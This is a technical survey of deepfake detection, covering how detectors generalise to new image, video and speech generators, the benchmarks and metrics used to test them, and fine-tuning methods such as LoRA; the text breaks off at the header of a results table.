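# Adapting deepfake detectors: transfer learning, fine-tuning, distillation and meta-learning, and how far each generalises

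## Deepfake detectors and the problem of new generators

A deepfake is an image, video or speech recording that a computer system has made or altered to pass for genuine. A deepfake detector is a classifier that distinguishes deepfakes from genuine material. It usually does well on fakes from the systems that produced its training examples, and worse on fakes from newer systems. Because new systems keep coming out, anyone who runs a detector has to either keep adapting it or train it from the start to handle fakes that nobody has made yet.

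### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material made by swapping faces. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) examined how researchers have used the word since. Of the 659 papers in their sample that define it, 95.3% describe transferring one person's identity to another, and only 5.9% mention wholly invented people. Everyday use is now much broader.

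A face swap replaces one person's face in an existing picture or video with another's, keeping the original pose and expression. Reenactment keeps the person's identity but makes the face follow a second person's expressions or head movements. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "talking-face" for the variant in which an audio track drives the lips. Face editing alters a single attribute, such as hair or apparent age. Entire face synthesis generates the whole picture, and the person in it may not exist.

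*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) covers the two ways of cloning a voice. Text-to-speech turns written text into speech in the victim's voice, and voice conversion makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. By 2019, the best of these systems produced speech that listeners could not tell from the real speaker's.

Here, "generator" means any system or method that makes fakes, whether a neural network or an older graphics program. In speech papers, this is usually called an "attack".

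### From file to verdict

People are not very good at detecting deepfakes. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) showed real and manipulated faces to 143 participants, most of them computer science students. The participants were right 71% of the time on high-quality video and 61% on heavily compressed video, compared with 50% for guessing.

An automatic detector works in steps. For video, software first finds the face, cuts it out with some margin and scales it to a fixed size. An encoder, which is the large part of the network and usually comes pre-trained on other data, turns that crop into a list of numbers, the features. A much smaller classifier turns the features into one score, say between 0 (real) and 1 (fake). Written as a formula,

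$$f_\theta(x) = c\big(e(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, $e$ the encoder, $c$ the classifier and $\theta$ all the adjustable parameters of the two. A recent example is the detector of Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*. It takes up to 32 frames from a video, passes each face crop at 224 × 224 pixels through an encoder from Meta, scores it with a single linear layer, and averages the frame scores. Speech detectors follow the same plan without the face. The two baselines in Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), *ASVspoof 5*, read four seconds of raw waveform, which is 64,000 numbers.

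A detector gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. A new generator can cause two kinds of failure. If its fakes score no higher than real material, no threshold will separate the two. If they score lower than the old fakes but still higher than real material, the detector still ranks them correctly and only the threshold needs to change, which is much easier to fix.

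### The traces that generators leave

Most face swaps and reenactments find the face, synthesise a new one and blend it into the original frame. Rössler and colleagues describe how the method named Deepfakes synthesises the face with two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The two share an encoder but have separate decoders, one for each person. Passing the first person's face through the shared encoder and the second person's decoder produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

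The last stage leaves an edge. If $F$ is the new face, $B$ the original frame and $M$ a mask with values between 0 and 1, the finished fake is

$$I = M \odot F + (1 - M) \odot B,$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Cameras and compression software stamp each photograph with a fairly uniform pattern of noise, and at the border of the mask two such patterns meet. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) introduced a detector that predicts a map of this border, $4M(1-M)$, which is 0 where a pixel comes from one image alone and 1 where the two mix half and half. Blends of two real photographs are enough to train it. An image synthesised whole has no such border, though, and the method has nothing to find there.

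Generating an image also leaves marks in it. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) studied GANs (generative adversarial networks), which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network. A GAN starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it step by step into a full image, filling in the missing pixels each time. Frank and colleagues broke images into their spatial frequencies, averaged the results over 10,000 images at a time, and found grid-like patterns that photographs lack. To test whether this filling-in caused the patterns, they trained the same GAN with three ways of filling in pixels and found that more elaborate methods produced smoother spectra. Many newer generators work on a compressed version of the image and then use a decoder to produce the full image. Yermakov and colleagues use the marks left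 by that decoder to detect fakes.

The last step in generating speech is usually a vocoder, a network that turns a spectrogram (a chart of which frequencies sound when) into a waveform. The spectrogram lacks part of the original signal, so the vocoder has to fill it in. To isolate the effect, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, converted 13,201 real clips to spectrograms and rebuilt each one with six different vocoders. The words, speaker and room stayed the same, so any differences came from the vocoder, and each of the six left its own visible pattern. This cue also becomes outdated. According to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), detectors trained on vocoder-based systems learn narrow spectral cues and fail on newer systems, particularly diffusion-based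 ones, which generate output by removing noise in steps.

### The datasets that recur

Seven collections turn up again and again in this literature.

- FaceForensics++ starts from 1,000 YouTube videos. In its current form it adds 4,000 fakes from four generators: Deepfakes and FaceSwap, which swap faces, and Face2Face and NeuralTextures, which reenact them. Most face detectors train on it.
- Celeb-DF holds 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 5,639 face swaps, all from one generator. Li and colleagues have since extended it to 22 generators under the name Celeb-DF++.
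- DF40 covers 40 generators in four groups: swapping, reenactment, entire face synthesis and editing. As *Towards Interactive Deepfake Analysis* (2025) explains, its real faces come from FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, and each generator has its own subset, so researchers can train on one group and test on another.
- ForenSynths, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, contains images of many subjects, not only faces, from 11 generators. The training images come from just one of them, a GAN called ProGAN.
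- ASVspoof 2019 LA has 107 speakers, whom the VCTK speech corpus recorded in a sound-deadened room. LA stands for logical access: the fake goes straight into the system, as over a telephone line, with no loudspeaker in between. Six generators appear in training and 13 in the test, 11 of them new.
- ASVspoof 5 draws on far more speakers and on ordinary recording devices. Its 32 attacks split into 8 for training, 8 for development and 16 for the test, with no overlap.
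- In-the-Wild, which Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, collected from the internet, has 17.2 hours of fake and 20.7 hours of real speech from 58 politicians and other celebrities. It serves only for testing.

### Two different averages

A domain is a body of data with a common origin, such as a single generator, dataset or recording condition. Researchers choose how finely to divide data into domains, so FaceForensics++ may count as one domain or four. A detector's source domains are those that supplied its training data, and its target domain is the one where it has to work. Distribution shift means that the source and target data differ statistically.

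Training needs a loss $\ell$, a number that is small when the score fits the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, charges about 0.01 when a fake gets a score of 0.99 and about 4.6 when it gets 0.01. Given $n$ labelled source items $x_i$, with $y_i = 1$ for fake and $y_i = 0$ for real, training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$L_{\text{source}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

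Doing this on all the source data mixed together is pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). What the user of the detector cares about is another average, over everything the target domain $D_T$ might deliver:

$$R_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_T}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)\big].$$

If source and target follow the same distribution and $n$ is large, the first average is a good estimate of the second, as long as the network has not memorised its examples. Under distribution shift, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose every fake in the training data has both a grid pattern peculiar to one generator and a fainter flaw that all generators share. A detector can bring the first average close to zero by relying on the grid alone, and nothing in the formula favours the shared flaw. Training tends to produce a detector that relies on whichever trace is easiest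 to learn.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, found that a detector's features clustered fakes by generator, even though its training labels only distinguished real from fake. They also trained Xception, an older convolutional network, on the reenactment fakes in DF40 and measured its AUC, the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real item. The AUC was 0.998 on reenactment, 0.677 on entire face synthesis and 0.377 on face editing. Chance is 0.5, so the detector scored real faces higher than edited ones more often than not.

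Detectors can still work on some new generators, and changes to the training data can help. In the ForenSynths experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on ProGAN images alone and measured average precision, another ranking score with chance at 50%. It reached 96.3% on StyleGAN, a close relative of ProGAN, and 72.2% on the more distant BigGAN. Randomly blurring and compressing the training images raised the BigGAN score to 88.2% but cut the face-swap score from 98.2% to 66.3%. More recently, Yermakov and colleagues tested 15 earlier detectors on 19 face datasets. The best averaged an AUC of 96.2% on the datasets of blended fakes, but none got above 78.1% on the datasets of entirely synthetic faces. Their own detector, TwinD, reached 95.6% on the synthetic faces. Its training set included real frames rebuilt by a single autoencoder, so it could learn decoder marks common to many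 generators.

Detectors also face real recordings that differ from those they were trained on. Müller and colleagues trained RawNet2, a speech detector, on ASVspoof 2019. Its equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent) was 4.4% on that dataset's own test and 33.9% on In-the-Wild. Adding the test portion, with its 11 further generators, to the training data lowered the In-the-Wild figure only to 33.1%. Müller and colleagues point out that every part of ASVspoof 2019 is based on the same studio recordings, so the added data still lacked podcasts and speeches like those in In-the-Wild.

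### What data there are from the new generator

Which method can help depends mostly on what data the detector's operator can get. If the generator is public, the operator can run it to make thousands of fakes whose labels are certain. A closed service, or a fraud case with three confirmed recordings, provides only a handful of examples. A platform may have many recent uploads without knowing which are fake. If the generator does not exist yet, the operator has no examples of its output. The same generator may pass through all of these situations within a few months of its release.

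| From the new generator | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Many labelled fakes | Fine-tuning | Training continues on the new fakes, for some or all of the detector's parameters. |
| Many labelled fakes | LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | The original weights stay frozen and training fits only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. |
| Many labelled fakes | Knowledge distillation | A student network learns to reproduce the outputs or features of a teacher, for instance the old detector, whose skills it should keep. |
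| A few labelled fakes | Meta-learning for adaptation | Earlier training on many small simulated tasks prepares the detector to adjust from a few examples. |
| Only unlabelled material | Domain adaptation | Training brings source and target features closer together, or treats the detector's own confident verdicts as labels. |
| Nothing | Pooled training (ERM) | All source data go into one mix, and training minimises the average loss. |
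| Nothing | Pseudo-fakes | Researchers alter real images or recordings to imitate traces that many generators share. |
| Nothing | MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) | Each training step updates the detector on some source domains and checks the result on others. |

Transfer learning, the reuse of a network trained for another task, has no row in the table because nearly every current detector starts with it. Methods in different rows can also be combined. LoRA, for example, limits what training can change, and it works with pooled training or MLDG as well as with fine-tuning. Meta-learning appears twice because the term covers two aims, which Kukanov, Laakkonen and Hautamäki (2026) distinguish in *How Meta-Learning Shapes LoRA Adapter Geometry in Speech Deepfake Detection*. One is to adapt quickly once examples from the target are available. The other, domain generalisation,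 is to perform well on a target without any examples from it.

The bottom rows hold only if no decision uses target data. An operator who trains five detectors without target data but keeps the one that scores best on labelled target fakes has used those labels. Yermakov and colleagues avoided this by fixing the length of training in advance and averaging the last five checkpoints instead of picking one.

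## How to test whether a detector generalises

Researchers test generalisation with five main designs. Each is usually harder for the detector than the one before it, but a new dataset of familiar face swaps can be easier than a single generator of an unfamiliar kind.

### Same generator, other generators, another dataset

The easiest test uses new items from the generators that supplied the training data. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which researchers split the data at random, for example 70% for training and 30% for testing. A good score shows that the detector has done more than memorise its training examples, unless frames from the same video appear in both sets. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), a benchmark of talking-face videos, has a stricter version in which nobody in the test videos appears in the training videos.

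A high score on this test doesn't show that a detector will work on other generators. DeepFakesON-Phys, which looks for signs of a pulse in the face, had an AUC of 0.999 on the face swaps in Celeb-DF. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports that the published model's AUC was only 0.576 on videos from seven talking-face generators, and 0.384 on one of them, SadTalker.

The second design changes the generator but stays within one dataset. The real videos still come from the same source, so a drop in the score suggests that the change in fakes caused it. Li and colleagues retrained eight detectors on the single face-swap generator in the original Celeb-DF and tested them on the other generators in Celeb-DF++. The detectors averaged only about 72%, and their scores fell even on other face swaps. This design doesn't test detectors on real videos from other sources.

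Testing on another dataset also changes the real recordings, the cameras and the compression. This is closer to actual use, but it makes a drop in performance harder to explain. The new dataset may not contain new generators either. According to *DeepFake Doctor*, cross-dataset tests of audio-video detectors generally cover only the manipulation types that both datasets share. For speech, *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) uses a scheme from Kwok and colleagues that separates the effect of the real recordings from that of the fakes. It pairs each generator's fakes with several collections of real speech and computes an EER for every pair. If the errors are high with one collection and low with the others, the real recordings in that collection are the problem.

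*VIGIL* (2026) combines several of these steps in a five-level test. Its own detector was 98.6% accurate on familiar generators, 96.7% on new architectures, 95.5% on new models, 89.5% on new kinds of task and 86.0% on material from the wild. The last figure is an average across four sources, and accuracy on the hardest was 72.2%.

### Leaving one generator out

With ten generators, a researcher can train ten detectors, leaving a different generator out of the training data each time, and test each detector on the generator it missed. This uses every generator for both training and testing, and the results give a spread as well as an average. *TalkingHeadBench* runs this kind of test twice, once changing only the generator and once changing the people as well, to separate the two effects.

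Holding one generator out of training is a weak test when its close relatives stay in the training data, as they usually do. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 aren't much of a test for a detector trained on version 1.5. Some datasets make this worse by combining manipulations. FakeAVCeleb, for instance, has some clips with only a face swap and others with the same kind of swap plus artificial lip movements. *DeepFake Doctor* treats the two as one method and removes both from the training set together.

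Withholding more generators from training makes the test harder. *UniGADD* (2026) withholds between 3 and 13 at a time, with ten random selections for each number. When the number rose from 3 to 13, its detector lost 15.1 points of accuracy on the withheld generators, and an earlier detector from Ojha and colleagues lost 30.9. Withholding only one generator would not have shown how much more the earlier detector depends on varied training data.

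### Training on the past, testing on later generators

When one generator is left out for testing, the detector may still train on newer generators, which gives it the benefit of hindsight. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) removes that advantage by ordering 36 image generators by release date, from March 2017 to August 2024, and dividing them into nine groups of four. At each step, the detector trains on all groups so far and is tested on both those groups and the next four generators.

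The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the large image encoder DINOv2, averaged an AUC of 94.2% on the next four generators. That average includes a sharp fall when detectors trained on generators up to June 2022 were first tested on Stable Diffusion, and a smaller one when earlier diffusion-based generators appeared. Release order therefore matters most when the underlying technology changes.

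Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, ran a similar test and got a far worse result. They updated four small networks on six datasets in order of release, using eight different strategies. Some combinations kept much of their performance on earlier datasets, but the AUC on later ones stayed near the chance level of 0.5. They concluded that each generator leaves a unique signature that does not transfer to others. The AI-GenBench results suggest that this is not a general rule. Fontana and colleagues used much smaller encoders and far fewer sources than AI-GenBench, and their datasets jump from face-swap videos to whole images from Stable Diffusion. They also averaged over all later datasets, not just the next few generators.

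Chronological tests come closest to what an operator will experience, but they only show how a detector would have performed in the past. The next change in technology may be larger or smaller than the arrival of Stable Diffusion.

### Accuracy, AUC and EER

A detector with a threshold $t$ on its score $s(x)$ can make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate $FA(t)$ is the share of real items it flags, and the miss rate $M(t)$ is the share of fakes it lets through.

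Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the test items are fake,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,(1 - M(t)) + (1-\pi)\,(1 - FA(t)).$$

It therefore depends on the mix. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of commercial and open detectors, 79% of the images are fake, so a program that answers "fake" every time has an accuracy of 79%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by weighting real and fake equally:

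$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M(t) + FA(t)\big).$$

The same program would get 50%.

AUC needs no threshold. As a formula, it is

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{fake}}) > s(x_{\text{real}})\big),$$

with ties counting as half. The name stands for the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.

The EER is the value of $FA(t)$ and $M(t)$ at the threshold $t$ where they are equal. On a finite test set the two rates seldom match exactly, so the usual estimate is their average at the threshold where they are closest, as *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) describes.

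AUC and accuracy can favour different detectors. On the next four generators in AI-GenBench, DINOv2 had a higher AUC than the image encoder CLIP (94.2% against 92.0%), but CLIP had higher accuracy (85.3% against 84.1%).

### When the threshold no longer fits

Suppose real recordings from the source domain score about 0.2 and fakes about 0.8, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. In the target domain, real recordings score about 0.6 and fakes about 0.9. Every fake still scores higher than every real recording, so the AUC is 1 and the EER is 0, but the detector flags every recording as fake because all the scores are above 0.5.

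*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that a leading speech detector had an EER of 0.21% on its source domain, ASVspoof 2019 LA, and 11.2% on In-the-Wild. With the threshold kept from the source data, the detector rejected 78.7% of the real speech in In-the-Wild and let through 0.3% of the fakes. The average of these two error rates was 39.5%, more than three times the 11.2% EER. On a second target, ASVspoof 2021 DF, the EER was 7.9% and the detector rejected 33.9% of real speech.

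The discrepancy arises because the EER takes its threshold from the labelled test set, which an operator doesn't have. Zhou and Wang also prove that applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to the scores cannot change the EER. Since $g(s(x))$ puts all items in the same order as $s(x)$, every threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new scale that flags exactly the same items. The available pairs of error rates are therefore identical, and so are the EER and the AUC. Zhou and Wang recommend reporting both error rates at a threshold carried over from the source data, next to the EER. Balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance is one minus the average of the two error rates at that threshold.

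Testing at a fixed threshold has the opposite drawback, because a detector that ranks items well can still get a poor result. In *VendorBench-100*, the detector DRCT ranked fakes above real images better than any other open-source entry, but it missed a large share of the fakes because its default threshold was too conservative. An operator can correct the threshold with some labelled target data.

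### False alarms when fakes are rare

Test sets are often about half fake, but real traffic usually isn't. Suppose 1% of 10,000 clips are fake, and a detector misses 5.69% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5.69% of the real clips. It would catch about 94 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 563 of the 9,900 real clips, so only about one in seven of its roughly 657 flags would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake clips, about 94% of its flags would be right.

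The share of flags that are right is the precision. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-M)}{\pi\,(1-M) + (1-\pi)\,FA}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the miss rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example in which one item in 1,000 is fake and the detector catches 90% of fakes. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision is 8.3%. Cutting that rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%.

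The share of images that are fake can change which detector an operator should choose. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single image detector with an ensemble. When 1% of images were fake, precision was 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble, whose false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

AUC can hide the problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no moderator would use. It is more useful to measure the share of fakes a detector catches when it may flag at most 1% of real items. *TalkingHeadBench* reports this share at limits of both 1% and 0.1%. The system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) caught 58% of fake images but only 24% of fake videos at 1% false alarms on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes from the wild.

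### How a good score can mislead

A detector's score is too high if researchers used the target data to choose its settings or final version. One safeguard is to test on material that did not exist when they made those choices. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors whose final versions were all chosen using a dataset called Chameleon. It reports separate scores for 14 generators that came out after Chameleon's release in December 2024. DINO-MAC's AUC was 91.5% on all 33 generators but 85.6% on those 14, whereas SPAI's stayed at about 82%. Newer generators may be harder to detect, but that alone would not explain why only some detectors scored lower on them.

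Test items can also leak into training by accident. DF40 labels several of its generators as unknown. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) finds that many of the test images from these generators also appear in the dataset's combined training set, and warns that held-out data is not necessarily unseen.

Test results can also mislead when the real and fake items differ in source or processing. If the real photographs come from a website that compresses them and the fakes come straight from the generator, a detector can score well by recognising compression. It will still score well on any test set with the same mismatch, so testing on new generators may not reveal the problem. Researchers can reduce the risk by making each fake from a real item in the same dataset and processing both in the same way.

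Chance affects a detector's test score more than many results tables suggest. Training starts from random values and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) ran each experiment with three seeds. One run of a CLIP-based detector had an AUC of 90.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 90.6% to 91.0%. The mean of all three runs was 92.1%, well outside that interval, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The interval only reflected which images happened to be in the test set, not differences between seeds. Researchers therefore need several runs of each training method to compare two methods fairly. Kukanov and colleagues, for example, ran both of theirs with the same five seeds.

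A detector updated to catch a new generator may get worse at catching old ones. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues updated a smaller CLIP-based detector on each new group of generators without retraining it on the earlier ones. Its average AUC on past generators was 82.1%, compared with 92.0% when they retrained it on everything. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) found that a detector trained on a 2025 dataset also did poorly on older benchmarks, while one trained on FaceForensics++, from 2019, did well across a wider range of years.

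### Thirty image detectors in 2023

In *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic study of the problem in image detectors. They trained each of five convolutional networks twice, once on Celeb-DF and once on the Face2Face fakes in FaceForensics++. They then made two fine-tuned versions of each of these ten detectors, using data that included some fakes from FaceSwap and NeuralTextures. One version changed only selected layers, mostly the last ones, and the other changed the whole network. They tested all 30 detectors on images from FaceSwap, NeuralTextures, Deepfakes and Google's DeepFakeDetection dataset.

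The ten original detectors had accuracies between 78.5% and 99.1% on test images from their own training datasets. Their average accuracies across the four new sets were between 51.9% and 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. XceptionNet, the most accurate on its own training dataset, dropped from 99.1% to 54.3%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy to as much as 84% on the two generators included in the fine-tuning, but no detector got above 66% on either of the other two sets.

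Li, Sun and colleagues then looked for the cause by testing the Celeb-DF detectors on images from an earlier release of that dataset, which used the same synthesis method. MesoNet, one of the smaller networks, scored 80.2% there, compared with 55.3% on the four new sets. But detectors trained on Face2Face gained little or nothing when the test images showed the same people as the training data. So the detectors had mostly learned the traces of a synthesis method rather than the faces of particular people. They also identified neurons that influenced the classification on every dataset, and proposed building future detectors around them. Detectors that scored close to chance already had these neurons, so having them is not enough to make a detector generalise.

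The study ranked detectors by how much accuracy they lost, which is a poor way to choose between them. A version of the network ShallowNet came first with a loss of 5.2 points, mainly because its accuracy was only 71.0% to begin with. Several others lost more but still scored higher on the new sets. Because the comparison used accuracy, it also cannot show how much of the loss came from misplaced thresholds.

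### Nine seen and 17 unseen methods in 2026

Newer detectors, which start from much larger pre-trained encoders, do better than this. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*FaceJev*, November 2026) retrained seven recent detectors on the same 66,914 face images, with fakes from nine manipulation methods. They tested the detectors on 78,950 other images from those nine methods and on 30,475 images from 17 methods absent from training. The unseen methods fall into six categories, from face swaps and talking faces to changes in one region of the face, and each category counts equally. All figures are balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

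Five of the retrained detectors use only an image encoder. FakeVLM and Veritas are built on language models that accept images, and so is FaceJev, Peng and colleagues' new detector. FaceJev answers eight yes-or-no questions about parts of the face and classifies the image as fake if any part looks wrong.

| Detector | Seen methods (%) | Unseen methods (%) | Best unseen category (%) | Worst unseen category (%) |
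|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDD | 97.0 | 70.3 | Regional, 82.8 | Editing, 50.6 |
| FSFM | 89.2 | 67.9 | Swapping, 83.5 | Regional, 51.5 |
| Effort | 95.5 | 75.4 | Synthesis, 82.4 | Talking, 65.0 |
| GenD | 90.3 | 74.8 | Editing, 87.6 | Regional, 53.8 |
| DiCoME | 95.2 | 77.0 | Swapping, 86.0 | Regional, 61.8 |
| FakeVLM | 97.4 | 74.1 | Regional, 96.2 | Editing, 61.7 |
| Veritas | 95.1 | 73.2 | Regional, 95.1 | Editing, 57.2 |
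| FaceJev | 97.5 | 84.2 | Regional, 99.4 | Editing, 76.9 |

The seven retrained detectors scored 15 to 27 points lower on unseen methods than on seen ones. Their scores on seen methods poorly predicted their scores on unseen ones. For example, UDD beat GenD by almost 7 points on seen methods but trailed it by more than 4 on unseen ones.

FaceJev's 7.2-point lead over DiCoME depends heavily on one category, regional manipulation. Without it, FaceJev averages 81.2% and DiCoME 80.0%. Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from the underlying language model. When Peng and colleagues trained that model on plain real-or-fake labels, without the questions about facial parts, it reached 78.6% across all six categories, more than any of the seven retrained detectors.

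The scores on methods seen in training also call for some caution. Five of the nine training methods come from a collection that contains only fakes, so Peng and colleagues added real faces from two other datasets. On these five methods, FaceJev scored at least 99% for the image as a whole, but it identified which facial parts were wrong less reliably than on FaceForensics++. This could be because the detector partly recognised where an image came from, but flaws in the part labels could also explain it.

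## Starting from a pre-trained network: what to train and what to freeze

CLIP, the most common pre-trained encoder in image detectors, learned to match 400 million pictures to their captions. The training part of FaceForensics++ has only 720 real videos and 2,880 fakes. With so few examples, it matters how much of the encoder is trained. Training too little of it leaves the detector with features meant for recognising objects and people, while training too much can overwrite features that would have helped with other generators, because fitting the training data doesn't require them.

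### The options, from least trained to most

The encoders in this section are transformers. A transformer cuts an image into patches, or a recording into short time steps, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer lets the tokens exchange information, and a small network processes each token separately. Many image encoders add a classification token, which gathers information about the whole image. The large encoders that most detectors use have 24 blocks and 1,024 numbers per token.

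| What training changes | Typical number of trained parameters | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 2,050 | Two scores computed from 1,024 features |
| Prompts | 12,288 | 16 vectors of 768 numbers |
| Normalisation layers | 98,304 | Two layers in each of 24 blocks, with 2,048 numbers per layer |
| Adapter | 589,824 | Two matrices of 768 × 384 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 786,432 | 96 corrections of 8,192 weights |
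| Everything | About 304 million | The whole image encoder |

Training only the classifier, also called linear probing, takes the least compute, because the encoder can run once per image and the classifier can be trained on the stored features. The encoder's weights don't change, so it keeps what it learned in pre-training, but the method only works if a linear boundary in the encoder's feature space already separates real images from fake ones.

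A linear classifier on a frozen encoder can sometimes nearly match a specialised detector. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the features from each layer of several frozen encoders. On AIGVDBench, which covers 31 video generators, they trained with fakes from only one generator and reached an average AUC of 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for Effort, the best specialised detector. On Celeb-DF++ their classifier reached 79.7%, behind Effort's 83.0% but ahead of seven other detectors. However, these figures come from whichever layer did best on the test data. On Celeb-DF++ the AUC fell from 79.7% at layer 6 to 48.3% at layer 11, and an operator without labelled fakes from the target would not know which layer to use.

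Prompts can be used to adapt image encoders that come with a matching text encoder, such as CLIP's. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with those of a phrase such as "a photo of a fake". Prompt tuning replaces most of the words in the phrase with trainable vectors. If the image encoder stays frozen, the detector is still a linear classifier on the original features, restricted to the directions that the text encoder can produce.

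Normalisation layers sit inside every block and keep the numbers in a token on a common scale. For a token $h$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the layer computes

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + b.$$

Training adjusts the scales $\gamma$ and the shifts $b$ and freezes the large weight matrices. It can therefore amplify some features and dampen others throughout the encoder.

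An adapter is a small trainable network added to a frozen one. It usually computes a correction and adds it to the original features, which lets it combine them in new ways. An adapter at the end of the encoder cannot recover details that earlier blocks have discarded. Forensics Adapter avoids this limitation by running a second network alongside CLIP, trained to find blending traces.

Full fine-tuning gives the detector the most freedom to adapt, but it also takes the most computing resources, because the optimiser must track hundreds of millions of weights and each version of the detector is a complete new network. It also carries the greatest risk of overwriting useful features.

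### How LoRA reduces the number of weights

LoRA changes the weight matrices themselves, but only in a restricted way. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, which makes 1,048,576 weights. Full fine-tuning replaces $W_0$ with $W_0 + \Delta W$, where all 1,048,576 entries of $\Delta W$ can vary independently. LoRA instead requires

$$\Delta W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{1024\times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times 1024},$$

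so that the layer's output becomes

$$h = W_0x + A(Bx).$$

The matrix $B$ maps the 1,024 inputs to $r$ numbers, and $A$ maps those to 1,024 outputs. Together they have $2048r$ weights. At rank $r = 4$, that is 8,192, or 1/128 of the original number of weights.

Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki (2025), in *Mixture of Low-Rank Adapter Experts in Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, applied such corrections to the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0. They corrected four matrices in each of its 24 attention layers. At rank 4, these 96 corrections have $96 \times 8{,}192 = 786{,}432$ weights. Including the 447,000 parameters of their classifier, they trained 1.23 million parameters, compared with 317.8 million for full fine-tuning.

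The saving applies to training and storage, but the detector still has to run the whole encoder on every recording. An operator can keep one small pair of matrices per data source, or add $AB$ to $W_0$ after training so that the correction adds no running time. However long training lasts, a rank-4 correction can respond to only four directions in its input.

### Does training less work better?

*Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, which introduces the detector GenD, compares most of these options on the same CLIP encoder, with every version trained on FaceForensics++. Average AUC on 13 other datasets was 76.1% when training only the classifier, 90.8% when training the normalisation layers, 91.9% with LoRA and 57.9% with full fine-tuning. Small changes to the encoder therefore raised AUC by about 15 points over training the classifier alone, while the choice between normalisation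 layers and LoRA made a difference of about 1 point.

LoRA's score of 91.9% is surprising, because the same paper rejects it for overfitting. Even at rank one, LoRA brought the training AUC to 99.99% within two epochs (passes through the training data). A detector with few trainable parameters can therefore still fit its training set almost perfectly, though it may also generalise well, as LoRA's score shows.

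The very low score for full fine-tuning may reflect the training settings more than the method. The comparison changed only the component under test, and the GenD recipe raises the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 0.0003. That rate may suit training 100,000 parameters, but it can quickly ruin a pre-trained encoder when all 304 million are trained. Laakkonen and colleagues fully fine-tuned their speech encoder with a maximum learning rate of 0.00001, and its performance did not collapse.

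Full fine-tuning also did well in *AdaptPrompt*, by Jiang, Alam and colleagues (2026). They trained detectors either on 720,000 images, half of them ProGAN fakes, or on their own Diff-Gen collection of 100,000 Stable Diffusion 1.5 fakes and as many real photographs. They tested them on images from GANs, diffusion models and three commercial tools (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and DALL-E 3). The table gives average precision in per cent, first as the mean of the three groups and then for the commercial tools alone.

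| What training changed | ProGAN: all groups | ProGAN: commercial tools | Diff-Gen: all groups | Diff-Gen: commercial tools |
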